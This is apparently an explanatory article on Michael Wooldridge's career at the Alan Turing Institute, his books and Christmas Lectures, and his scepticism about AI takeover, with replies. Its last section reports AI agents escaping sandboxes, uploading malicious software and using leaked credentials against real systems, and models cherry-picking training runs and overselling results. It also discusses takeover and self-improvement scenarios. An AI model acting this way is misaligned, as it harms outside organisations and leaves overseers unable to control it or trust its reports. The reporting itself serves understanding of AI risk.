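# Michael Wooldridge's leadership at the Alan Turing Institute and his scepticism about existential risk from AI

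## Wooldridge's posts at the Alan Turing Institute, 2018 to 2024

Michael Wooldridge is a computer scientist at the University of Oxford and one of the founders of the study of multi-agent systems, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) concerned with how programs interact. From 2018 he also worked with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, where he directed research until early 2024. The British public knows him better for explaining AI in popular books and the 2023 Royal Institution Christmas Lectures, and as a sceptic who thinks that talk of AI destroying humanity distracts from nearer harms. Some biographies still list a Turing title that he gave up in 2024.

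### His work on agents

Wooldridge took his doctorate at Manchester in 1992 and then spent twelve years as a professor at the University of Liverpool, where he headed the computer science department and later the larger school that included it, according to *Michael Wooldridge*, a biography on the website of his Large Agent Collider research project. He moved to Oxford on 1 June 2012 and headed computer science there from 2014 to 2021. He is now the Ashall Professor of the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence, according to Hertford College's *Professor Michael Wooldridge*.

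In Wooldridge's field, an agent is an AI system that acts on its own to pursue goals a user has delegated to it. A multi-agent system is several agents that interact, each with its own goals. Suppose two colleagues each ask a software assistant to arrange a meeting between them. One wants a morning slot and the other wants to keep mornings free. The assistants exchange proposals, and each serves its user by holding out for something better. If both hold out indefinitely, the meeting never happens, which neither user wanted. Neither program has malfunctioned, and the failure comes from the conflict between their goals. Wooldridge therefore works largely with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and in particular with equilibria, situations in which no agent could do better by changing its own behaviour alone.

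The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Ashall Professor of the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence, University of Oxford* describes his article *Intelligent agents: Theory and practice* as the defining publication of this field, and he also wrote its main textbook. The technology found only niche uses for decades, until the arrival of large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text and are the basis of chatbots such as ChatGPT. The University of Oxford's *Professor Wooldridge awarded Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Senior Fellowship* explains that developers have rushed to build systems in which several such models interact, often without knowing about the earlier research. The fellowship, a 2024 award from a private research funder, pays for him to work on the foundations of these newer systems.

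In the dispute over AI's dangers, misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. An assistant that deleted its owner's other appointments to free a morning would be misaligned, but the deadlocked assistants are not, because each is doing what its owner asked. An existential risk is a risk that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose control over its future.

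### Sharing the AI programme

Five universities (Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, University College London and Warwick) founded the Turing in 2015 with the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funder of science. It is a charity with its registered office in the British Library. It began with data science and added AI in 2017 on the government's recommendation. A board of trustees sets its direction, an executive team manages it, and in Wooldridge's time programme directors below the executive were responsible for particular fields. The Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2022-23* (2023) lists fourteen of them. A programme director therefore had a real say in one area of research but only modest influence over the institute as a whole.

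Wooldridge's connection with the Turing goes back to 2018, though it is unclear what position he held at first. Adrian Weller, a machine-learning researcher, became the institute's programme director for AI in February of that year, according to the University of Cambridge's *Dr Adrian Weller appointed as Programme Director for Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

By the summer of 2021 Wooldridge was sharing the job. The University of Oxford's *Global leaders named as Turing AI World-Leading Researcher Fellows* calls him "Co-Programme Director for AI", and the university's shorter notice of the same awards, *Two Oxford University professors appointed first Turing Artificial Intelligence Research Fellows* (2021), is dated 30 July 2021. The co-directorship could have begun at any time from 2018 to that July. The Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2021-22* (2022) lists Weller, Wooldridge and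 Sethu Vijayakumar, a professor of robotics at Edinburgh, as programme directors for AI. Any credit or blame for the Turing's AI research in these years should therefore be shared among them, at least while all three were in post.

### The Large Agent Collider

In July 2021, Wooldridge received a Turing AI World-Leading Researcher Fellowship. Because the award carries Alan Turing's name, its connection to the institute is often misunderstood. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funding body that includes EPSRC, funded the fellowship, and the institute was a partner in the wider scheme. The fellowship supported Wooldridge's own project at Oxford, the Large Agent Collider, whose results are separate from those of the programme he later directed at the Turing.

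The project is about agent-based modelling. An economist who wants to know how a market crash starts can write equations for the market as a whole, or simulate thousands of traders, give each a rule for when to buy and sell, and see what happens to the price as they trade. If a crash follows, it results from the traders' reactions to one another and was not programmed in directly. Wooldridge's team had already used such models to study "flash crashes", the sudden collapses that sometimes hit global markets. Banks and logistics firms also use agent-based models. The models' weakness is that it is hard to know when to trust their results.

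Wooldridge set out three aims, as the University of Oxford reported.

- **Building.** He wanted languages for writing models in which the assumptions are plain to see. An assumption that traders copy their neighbours, say, can decide the whole outcome, and in ordinary program code an outsider may never find it.
- **Populating.** The simulated agents have to behave realistically. A crash among traders who act like no real trader is not evidence about real markets.
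- **Validating.** This starts with calibration, which means adjusting a model's numbers until it reproduces what has already happened. Validation proper is the check that its predictions deserve trust.

UKRI contributed £3.5 million to the project, out of about £18 million for five fellows. The project partners, JP Morgan Chase and Accenture, contributed £60,000. According to the University of Oxford, the project, if it succeeded, would turn agent-based modelling from a matter of trial and error into an engineering discipline. This aim is scientific and rather technical, and has no direct bearing on whether AI might endanger humanity, but it does show Wooldridge's expertise in systems of many limited agents and in the difference between a persuasive simulation and a reliable one.

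### Foundational AI, 2022 to 2024

In May 2022 the Turing chose Wooldridge to lead what it presented as a major expansion of its AI research. Hertford College's *Mike Wooldridge to lead AI expansion at Alan Turing Institute* (2022) is dated 20 May. The new strand was called foundational AI, meaning research on the basic science of AI rather than its applications, and the institute linked it to the government's National AI Strategy. Mark Girolami, the Turing's chief scientist, made the announcement. Wooldridge kept his job at Oxford throughout.

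The University of Oxford's *Expansion of AI at the Alan Turing Institute* set out a broad remit covering "a range of foundational areas", including fundamental science that "complements and adds value to" other British researchers' work. Neither Oxford nor Hertford gave a budget or a target, so it is difficult to say what would have counted as success. The start date is also unclear. Oxford expected Wooldridge to begin "in the upcoming months", and he was in post by 31 March 2023, when the institute's list of programme directors listed him under foundational AI and Vijayakumar alone under artificial intelligence. Weller was no longer on that list; an undated University of Cambridge biography describes him as head of the Turing's work on safe and ethical AI.

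The documented output of the new foundational AI research programme is mostly meetings and public explanation. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a few months after Wooldridge's appointment, and the Turing turned its attention to foundation models, which are large general-purpose models. Large language models are the best-known kind. The similarity between the terms "foundational AI" and "foundation models" is a coincidence. In February 2023 the institute held a sold-out one-day symposium in London, attended by 250 people, on what these models are and what they might become able to do. It also briefed ministers' advisers and senior officials, and took part in a Cabinet Office discussion of generative AI that March. Wooldridge and Mhairi Aitken, an ethics researcher at the Turing, gave interviews to national newspapers and the BBC.

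Later in 2023 he gave one of three Turing Lectures on generative AI, alongside Aitken and Mirella Lapata of Edinburgh. The series drew more than 1,600 people in person and online, and the recordings passed 600,000 views. The institute's *Annual Report 2023–24* attributed these figures partly to Wooldridge's public profile.

Research is harder to find. The Alan Turing Institute labelled each of its ten research highlights for 2022-23 with the programmes behind it, and none has the foundational AI label. One of them, a method by which a company can prove that it trained a model fairly without revealing the model or the data, belongs to the older AI programme. That may be expected of a strand less than a year old. Still, the record on the technology that dominated the period is thin for a national institute whose representatives were telling the government how important it was to build a "sovereign"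 capability in foundation models, meaning one under the country's own control. It would be a mistake to blame Wooldridge for this. The executive and the trustees were responsible for deciding how much to spend on large models and whether to build any, and there is no evidence that he turned down a chance to do more.

### The reorganisation of February 2024

In March 2023, while Wooldridge was setting up his programme, the Alan Turing Institute (2023) published a strategy called Turing 2.0. It reorganised the institute's work around three "grand challenges": health, the environment, and defence and national security. Basic research would continue, but mainly to support these challenges.

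In mid-February 2024, the Turing appointed four directors of science and innovation, one for each challenge and one for fundamental research. The fundamental research post went to Andrew Duncan, a mathematician from Imperial College London who had earlier led a group in the Turing's engineering programme. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute hits ‘key milestone’ in AI strategy* reported that Wooldridge and the Cambridge computer scientist Jon Crowcroft became special advisers. Other coverage, such as UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute appoints directors to tackle societal issues*, did not mention the advisers.

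This was probably not a personal demotion. Of the fourteen programme directors in post in March 2023, only Tim Watson, in defence, got one of the four new directorships. The institute's next annual report no longer listed programme directors among its key staff, and the role seems to have been abolished. Wooldridge's directorship probably ended when Duncan was appointed, though this is an inference because the exact handover date is unclear.

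It is less clear when, or whether, Wooldridge stopped being an adviser. The Large Agent Collider biography, which gives citation counts from May 2024, lists him as a special adviser at the Turing. Neither his current Hertford College biography nor his own Oxford page, *Michael Wooldridge*, mentions a post at the Turing. He may have left quietly, or he may not think the role worth listing.

Hamad Bin Khalifa University's *Dr. Michael Wooldridge* and AI Speakers Agency's *Michael Wooldridge*, both undated, still give his 2022 title, Director of Foundational AI Research at the Turing. The agency's page also lists his Schmidt Sciences fellowship, which Schmidt Sciences' *Michael Woolridge* dates to 2024, so the title was very likely out of date when somebody last edited that page.

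### The institute's later troubles

Some of the Turing's problems are older than the reorganisation. The Alan Turing Institute later recounted that, in drawing up Turing 2.0, its leaders had acknowledged that its focus since 2015 had been diffuse, with research sometimes "siloed in independent programmes", and that short-term funding had held it back. Wooldridge helped to run one of the programmes during some of those years, but the criticism concerns the institute's design, which programme directors did not decide. A review panel still recommended five more years of support, according to UKRI's *Review to shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, and in April 2024 the Turing secured £100 million, its first multi-year settlement since 2015.

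The institute's more public difficulties all came after Wooldridge stopped being a director. It reduced its number of projects, which its chair called "a significant organisational transformation" in the Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025). In 2025 employees alleged that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had threatened to withdraw the Turing's funding unless it concentrated on defence. Jean Innes, chief executive since 2023, announced in September 2025 that she would step down once the restructuring was complete, as reported in Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025). Harin Sellahewa, a professor of computing at the University of Buckingham, told the magazine that with such a narrow focus the Turing could exclude many researchers and lose its claim to be the national institute for AI.

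The Turing was interested in defence before 2025. It made its partnership with the security service MI5 public in August 2022, and defence was one of the three grand challenges announced while Wooldridge was directing foundational AI. In 2025 the political pressure to focus on defence grew, and the institute gave it more weight. Wooldridge had left the directorship a year and a half before Innes announced her departure, and nothing connects him with either the decision to restructure or the turn to defence. Fundamental research has since changed directors again. According to a speaker's biography from SXSW London, its director is Jason McEwen of University College London, who is also the Turing's interim chief scientist.

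## What AI can and cannot do, in his books and the 2023 Christmas Lectures

Wooldridge wrote about AI for specialists long before he wrote for the public. *Reasoning about Rational Agents* (2000) is a work of logic that starts from the belief-desire-intention model, which computer scientists took from the philosophy of action. An agent in this model has beliefs about how the world is, desires about how it should be, and intentions, which are the desires it has committed to acting on. Wooldridge developed a formal language for stating how these should fit together as the agent acts and learns. For example, a scheduling assistant might intend to book a room for noon and then learn that the building closes at eleven. It would be irrational to keep both the belief and the intention, however clever the agent is at other things, so it should drop the intention or change the time. Much of his recent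 criticism of chatbots seems to rest on this standard.

His textbook, *An Introduction to MultiAgent Systems* (2002), explains how to build a single agent, then how agents with different interests reach agreement through auctions, bargaining or votes. The second edition (2009) has more on game theory.

His first popular book was a short illustrated guide to AI in the Ladybird Expert series (2018). Its main idea is that everyday software, such as digital assistants, already uses AI. He published a much fuller account for general readers in 2020.

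### The Road to Conscious Machines

Wooldridge's *The Road to Conscious Machines* came out in Britain in 2020 and in the US in January 2021 as *A Brief History of Artificial Intelligence*. In the introduction, which his American publisher Macmillan put online, he distinguishes the "grand dream" of AI, a machine with the full range of human abilities, from what most researchers work on, getting computers to do particular tasks that currently need a human brain. He complains that the press writes mainly about the dream. He also recalls jokingly telling a colleague that the book was "the story of AI through failed ideas", which is a fair description.

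The first boom ran from the mid-1950s to the mid-1970s. Researchers tried to program reasoning directly, with symbols and rules, and ran into combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities multiplies at every step. *The Road to Conscious Machines is an accessible and highly readable history* (Dunn, 2021) illustrates this with chess. Each player has 20 possible first moves, so there are 400 possible openings after both have moved. After five moves each, there are more than 69 trillion possible games. A program that tries every option will never finish, and a conversation or a busy motorway has far more options than a chessboard.

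In the early 1970s the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning report on AI for a British research council, and funding fell sharply in a period later called the first AI winter. Reviewers of Wooldridge's book disagree about whether the report was fair. Krzanowski (2021), in *The road to conscious machines*, thinks Lighthill was essentially right, because researchers were working from faulty assumptions. The geneticist Walter Bodmer, who knew several of the American pioneers, calls the report "extraordinarily short sighted" in *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* (2022).

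Expert systems brought the next boom. The idea was to interview a specialist, write down everything they knew as rules, and let the computer apply them. This worked for some narrow jobs but failed on common sense. The most ambitious attempt was Cyc, which the engineer Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to teach a computer all ordinary human knowledge. *Can a machine think?* (Curtis, 2020) recounts that Cyc's knowledge turned out patchy and its answers unpredictable. Computer scientists joked that the unit of bogusness was the micro-Lenat, since nothing could be as bogus as a whole Lenat.

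From the mid-1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligence had to come from acting in the real world, and he built robots to demonstrate this. Work on agents, Wooldridge's own subject, followed. Neural networks, which learn from examples, dated from the 1940s but had achieved little because they needed far more data and computing power than anyone had. When both became available this century, neural networks overtook other approaches under the name "deep learning".

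Wooldridge drew a cautious lesson from this history. In his essay *From the Golden Age to... Roombas*, written for the American edition, he doubted that deep learning alone would be "the magic ingredient" and expected the full recipe to include things nobody could yet guess. The history is a good reason to distrust confident promises, but it is a weaker guide to whether the current approach will stall, because an approach can seem to have failed for decades and then succeed, as neural networks did once computers were powerful enough. Wooldridge seems to accept this, since Bi (2025), introducing *Transcript for Interview with Michael Wooldridge*, attributes to him the view that the abandoned approaches "weren't wrong, they were just too early".

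### The tasks he called unsolved in 2020

An early figure in the book ranks tasks by difficulty, from arithmetic through complex games and driverless cars to human-level general intelligence, which Bodmer describes as "very far from being solved". According to Curtis, machines in 2020 could not understand a story well enough to answer questions about it, or interpret what was really happening in a picture. In *Book review*, the actuary Valentí Ramírez lists conversation, understanding jokes and telling stories among the abilities AI still lacked.

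AI can now do most of these things. Leading chatbots can read a novel and answer questions about it, hold a long conversation, and explain why a joke is funny. They also write stories, although readers will differ on whether the stories are any good.

Results with images are more mixed. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. They built the questions from ones that some model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, which suggests that the best systems can usually interpret an image. But visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text.

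Valentí Ramírez understood the book to predict fully autonomous cars within ten years. Wooldridge was more careful in his essay, where he called the technology "tantalizingly close" but said it might stay that way for decades. That was too pessimistic for city driving. In November 2026 Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* reported that Waymo was giving more than half a million driverless rides a week. The same month, California barred its cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure. Driverless cars now carry passengers in some cities, but they still cannot go everywhere a person can drive.

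Only human-level general intelligence has still not been achieved, at least if it means a machine as dependable as a competent person across the whole range of human tasks. Wooldridge never said that any of these things were impossible. Krzanowski reports that Wooldridge thought general intelligence was not close and that the field was not on the right track to reach it. The second claim looks weaker today than it did then, because deep learning solved the problems with stories and conversation.

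In the same introduction, he was more optimistic about live speech translation, predicting that it would be high-quality within a decade. Ordinary phones now offer a good version of it.

### Machine consciousness

Despite its title, the book leaves conscious machines to the last chapter. In a video called *Are conscious machines possible?*, Wooldridge argues briefly that they are. People are conscious, he says, and they are collections of atoms with "nothing magic about them", so he sees no logical reason why a machine could not be conscious too. In 2023 he similarly said he knew of no concrete scientific argument against machine consciousness being possible. He is also clear that nobody knows how to build such a machine, because nobody understands how neurons give rise to experience.

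If one accepts that people are entirely physical, the argument shows only that consciousness requires nothing beyond physics, not that a digital computer is the right sort of physical thing to have it. Someone who believes that consciousness depends on living cells, for example, could agree with every step and still deny that software will ever be conscious. The absence of a good argument against machine consciousness is only a reason to keep an open mind about it.

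Bodmer has a different complaint, about how AI researchers might study consciousness. Knowing all the inputs and outputs of a complicated machine is not enough to work out what happens inside it, so in his view a computer-based approach will not explain the mind without cell biology and genetics. This leaves open whether a machine could be conscious.

Wooldridge suggests one step towards conscious machines, which is a machine that can put itself in somebody else's position. He draws on the Oxford psychologist Robin Dunbar, who holds that humans evolved big brains to keep track of social relationships, such as what Bob thinks Alice thinks about Bob. Wooldridge said in the video that nobody knew how to take this step. Chatbots can now answer many written puzzles of this kind. It is hard to tell from the answers whether they model other minds or use a simpler method, and a correct answer is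 not evidence of experience in either case.

Krzanowski draws a related point from the book. Researchers might one day agree on a test for consciousness, like the one Turing proposed for intelligence, and call any system that passes it conscious. That would not settle whether the system was conscious in the way people are.

### The Christmas Lectures

The Royal Institution in London has held Christmas Lectures since 1825, when Michael Faraday founded them to interest young people in science. BBC Four broadcast Wooldridge's three lectures, titled "The Truth about AI", on 26, 27 and 28 December 2023. The main audience is 11 to 17 years old, according to the University of Oxford's *2023 Royal Institution Christmas Lectures*. He said he hoped viewers would come away able to navigate "this most exciting – and most hyped – area of science with confidence".

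The first lecture, "How to build an intelligent machine", covered what AI is and how its way of learning compares with the brain's. It included a live version of Turing's imitation game, in which a judge questions an unseen respondent and decides from the written answers whether it is a person or a machine. The machine passes if the judge cannot tell. According to the Royal Institution, the audience played the game to find out whether AI could pass in 2023. Wooldridge also showed drones learning to recognise structures in the lecture theatre and fly through them without a pilot.

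Another demonstration made a small neural network out of plumbing. According to *The Truth about AI* (Smith, 2024), liquid ran into containers, and a "neuron" switched on when there was enough of it. The network sorted things into categories, a task called classification. A single neuron could, for example, tell bananas from apples using two inputs, "long" and "yellow", each either 1 or 0. It would multiply "long" by a weight of 0.6 and "yellow" by 0.5, add the results, and fire, meaning "banana", if the total reached 1.

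A ripe banana scores 1.1, so the neuron correctly fires. A yellow apple scores 0.5, so it correctly stays off. A green banana scores 0.6, so it wrongly stays off. Training a network means showing it examples like these and adjusting the weights after each mistake. Once the weight on "long" has risen to 1, the neuron classifies all three correctly, without anyone writing a rule about green bananas. Large language models have billions of weights, but they also learn through many small corrections.

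"My AI life", the second lecture, was about the part AI already plays in daily life, often without people noticing. A dog called Freya helped to explain reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and gradually does more of those that earn a reward. DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014, used this method to train programs to play video games. Members of its AlphaFold team came to explain how AI predicts the shapes of proteins. The audience made a picture with an image generator, and Wooldridge asked who had created it: the AI, the person who used it, or the artists whose pictures it had learned from.

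In the third lecture, "The future of AI: dream or a nightmare?", Wooldridge rode in a driverless car, demonstrated deepfakes, and discussed bias and the spread of fake news. He then turned to a question the Royal Institution summarised as whether AI in charge of weapons could "accidentally begin wars" and so threaten human survival. The Royal Institution's *The Truth about AI 3/3* lists among the contributors Elke Schwarz, who studies the ethics of military technology, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist well known for warning that advanced AI could escape human control.

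Wooldridge presented a young audience with a threat to humanity's survival that does not require superintelligence. It arises if people give an AI control of weapons and an unlucky error follows. The AI does not have to want anything or outwit anyone. This is consistent with his dismissal of the singularity in *The Road*, and existing technology could already pose the danger.

### The Faraday Prize Lecture

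Wooldridge won the Royal Society's 2025 Michael Faraday Prize for communicating science to the public and delivered the prize lecture, "This is not the AI we were promised", on 18 February 2026. In the abstract for the Royal Society's *Michael Faraday Prize Lecture* (2026), he wrote that people had expected AI to be remorselessly logical. He said the AI that arrived instead does not know what is true, is "hopelessly inconsistent", has no sense of the limits of its knowledge or abilities, and is "comically suggestible".

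The lecture itself seems to have been gentler. Hertford College's *Professor Michael Wooldridge delivers Faraday Prize Lecture at Royal Society* (2026) reports that he insisted it was not a critique of AI and granted that these systems can do things beyond most people. He explained their oddity by contrasting two ways of producing an answer. A satnav computes the shortest route with a procedure that gives the same reliable result every time, an example of what he calls "algorithmic intelligence". A large language model matches patterns across vast quantities of text, and may respond to a request for directions with something that merely looks like a route.

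The claim that these models are inconsistent has held up best. Kelly and colleagues also scored models on whether they got a question right every time, across repeated tries and slightly altered versions. The five best models, which had scored 96% to 98% on a single try, averaged 86% on this measure, meaning a leading model gave at least one wrong answer on about one easy question in seven. This is far from "hopelessly" inconsistent, particularly as the researchers chose questions that models had previously got wrong. Random slips would also produce roughly this result. If a model is right 97% of the time and each try is independent, it will be right five times in a row only 86% of the time.

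Wooldridge also made a deeper claim in the lecture, that models struggle to revise their beliefs coherently when they learn something new. The assistant that keeps trying to book a closed building has this problem. Repeating a question does not test how a model revises its beliefs, so the exam supports this claim less than his claim that models' answers are unreliable.

AI models differ in how often they guess at questions they cannot answer correctly. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures this using factual questions. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at its maximum effort setting. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, also at maximum effort.

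Wooldridge's claim is therefore false as a statement about all language models, though it is a reasonable warning about some of the most capable ones. However, a model could achieve a low rate by declining to answer too often, including on questions it could answer correctly. A rate of 4% shows that a model can decline to answer, but is weaker evidence that it declines on the right questions. The test also covers only knowledge of facts, while Wooldridge also mentioned knowing which tasks one can carry out, which is a different skill.

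The claim that models cannot tell what is true is harder to assess. The argument for it is that they learn to predict text, and a false sentence can be as predictable as a true one. Models that decline to answer questions they cannot answer correctly are some evidence against it, since they must be detecting some difference between those questions and the ones they can. But a model that guesses wrongly on half the questions it cannot answer still gives its user many false answers without warning.

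The most striking evidence on AI reasoning comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Alpöge worked on it with the company's model, Claude, and guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (2026, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

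It is no longer tenable to say that language models are incapable of sustained reasoning. Wooldridge had not quite said this, but "pattern matching" poorly describes a system that helped settle a question mathematicians had failed to answer for more than 160 years. If the description is still right, pattern matching is far more powerful than the phrase suggests.

Still, his contrast helps explain why the proof was trusted. The checker, Lean, is algorithmic intelligence in his sense because it applies fixed rules and gives the same verdict every time. Claude did much of the work of finding the proof, which Lean could not have done, and Lean verified it. His guess that deep learning would need other ingredients holds up better here than his remark about truth. Outside mathematics and some kinds of programming, however, few questions can be checked this reliably, so users still have to rely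 on the model's judgement or look the answer up.

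## His arguments against existential-risk framings, and the replies

### What he denies

Wooldridge doubts that AI will threaten humanity's survival, but he does not claim that it never could. Evans (2023), in *With the rise of LLMs, what should we really be concerned about?*, interviewed him shortly before the Christmas Lectures and reports that he considers the threat overstated. "Nobody has ever given me a plausible scenario," he said. In 2025 he told Bi that the singularity, the supposed point at which AI improves itself so fast that people lose control of it, was "deeply implausible". His book has a chapter called "The Singularity Is Bullshit". In May 2026 he said that a robot takeover was not among his top five worries. To answer him, a critic has to show that a takeover is reasonably likely, since he could accept that it is conceivable.

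Wooldridge's denial must also be narrower than it sounds, since the accidental AI war he raised in his Christmas Lectures would threaten human survival. He probably means that nobody has given him a plausible account of AI taking over to pursue its own goals.

In May 2023 leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", comparing the risk with pandemics and nuclear war (quoted in full in Hoes and Gilardi, 2025, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*). The statement does not specify how AI would cause extinction, so someone who feared only an accidental war could agree with it and still share Wooldridge's view of a takeover. The disagreement is therefore about how a takeover would come about and how likely it is.

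### Looking under the hood

His simplest argument starts from how chatbots work. ChatGPT is a statistical algorithm that turns text into more text. He told Evans that there is no mind behind the screen and that the system does not contemplate a question before answering it. Without a mind, he argues, it has no ambitions, so anyone who understands how it works can see that it will not try to seize power.

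This was a fair claim about the chatbot of 2023. The argument is weak where it infers that a system with no ambitions is harmless unless a person misuses it. In Wooldridge's own field, an agent needs a delegated goal but no mind. Developers make a language model into an agent by connecting it to other software. The model writes a command, the software runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model writes the next command, sometimes for many hours. Every step is still text prediction, but the commands change things outside the chat window. No one can work out which commands the model will write just from knowing that it predicts text.

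In 2026 several such agents got into computer systems they were not supposed to access. An OpenAI agent under test broke out of its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, sees this more as a failure of containment than as the work of an attacker. By September the subject had reached the US Senate, where Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, gave evidence (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

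Anthropic published a detailed assessment of four cases of its own that September. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises in which Claude had to break into a simulated target and retrieve secret information. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. In the most serious case, a version called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

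Anthropic had at first described its cases as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation, but it later withdrew that reading. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the episode and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way and been reckless, meaning they pursued a narrow task even when this could do damage. It found no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the exercise.

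In a case separate from these four, testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately switched on internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

So the argument from mechanism no longer works, because a statistical algorithm did get out of the environment meant to hold it, and it needed no wish to escape. But these episodes are not the takeover scenario Wooldridge asked for. In Anthropic's four cases, the models had instructions to attack something, the usual safeguards were off, and each model kept to its exercise. One model stopped when it realised its target was real, although it usually carried on when the researchers replayed the episode. Anthropic also searched some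 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious as these four. A takeover would need a far more capable AI that kept going while people tried hard to stop it.

Others have tried to supply the scenario. Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI, where he pioneered the training of AI from human feedback, and he recently joined the company's board. On a podcast described in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he set out a concrete route to AI takeover. He thinks even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be so capable that people would have little chance of competing with it or controlling it. Wooldridge could still call this account implausible, but he could no longer say that nobody had offered one. Much now depends on how soon AI could become that capable.

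### The singularity

Wooldridge summarises and then rejects the singularity story, in which machines become as intelligent as people, use that intelligence to make themselves smarter, and the process spirals out of control. Researchers call the middle step recursive self-improvement. AISI's *Technical primer* uses the term for AI research that runs without any human intervention, and adds that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

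Self-improving AI leads to a singularity only if research gets harder more slowly than the researchers get faster, and nobody knows whether it does. Suppose an AI takes a year to design a successor that does research twice as fast. If the next improvement needs the same amount of research, it takes six months, the one after that takes three, and any number of generations will fit into two years. But if each improvement needs twice as much research as the one before, every generation takes a year, and AI keeps improving at a steady pace instead of running away, even though no person is involved.

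Wooldridge's own doubts probably begin at the first step. His video interview with Bi, *The First 80 years of AI, and What Comes Next*, has a chapter called "Why Foundation Models Won't Lead to AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Bi traces this scepticism partly to the cycles of hype Wooldridge has lived through, but there is now direct evidence on whether AI can do AI research, and it deserves more weight than those cycles.

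Epoch AI, a research group, tested this in October 2026. It gave two models 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and asked each to invent a training method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The benchmark was a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its past mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after correcting for the fact that its method slowed training down. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 devised a method that failed to improve performance, and the gain the model reported came from random variation.

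Both models then oversold their work. They had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckier results, which makes a useless method look good. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A human researcher would have had to check everything, which is a serious obstacle to AI improving itself without people. Newer models that knew of the human method did better but still did not fully solve the task. Owen and Bye nevertheless call recent progress exceptionally fast.

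The evidence on the other side concerns the pace of progress. Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model, and the model's "loss" measures how badly it predicts unseen text. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the record for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Across 13 models, tested on OpenAI's own code, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability its models typically give to the correct next piece of code used to grow by about 2% a year and now grows by about 17%.

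This striking change does not by itself show what caused it. In *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers the mundane explanation that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up its pretraining, and that solving the problem brought the gains from two years of ordinary human research all at once. The earlier slow stretch is also misleading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, scored about the same, although other kinds of training had made the later model much more capable. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement.

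METR has looked for the cause more directly at Anthropic, where its staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and that METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. Estimates of the new pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on the analysis. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the investigators found most informative.

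The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page on LessWrong, that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length. Anthropic may simply have had the same one-off gain a year later, in which case its pace should level off. Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, considers what follows if the acceleration compounds instead, and finds that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

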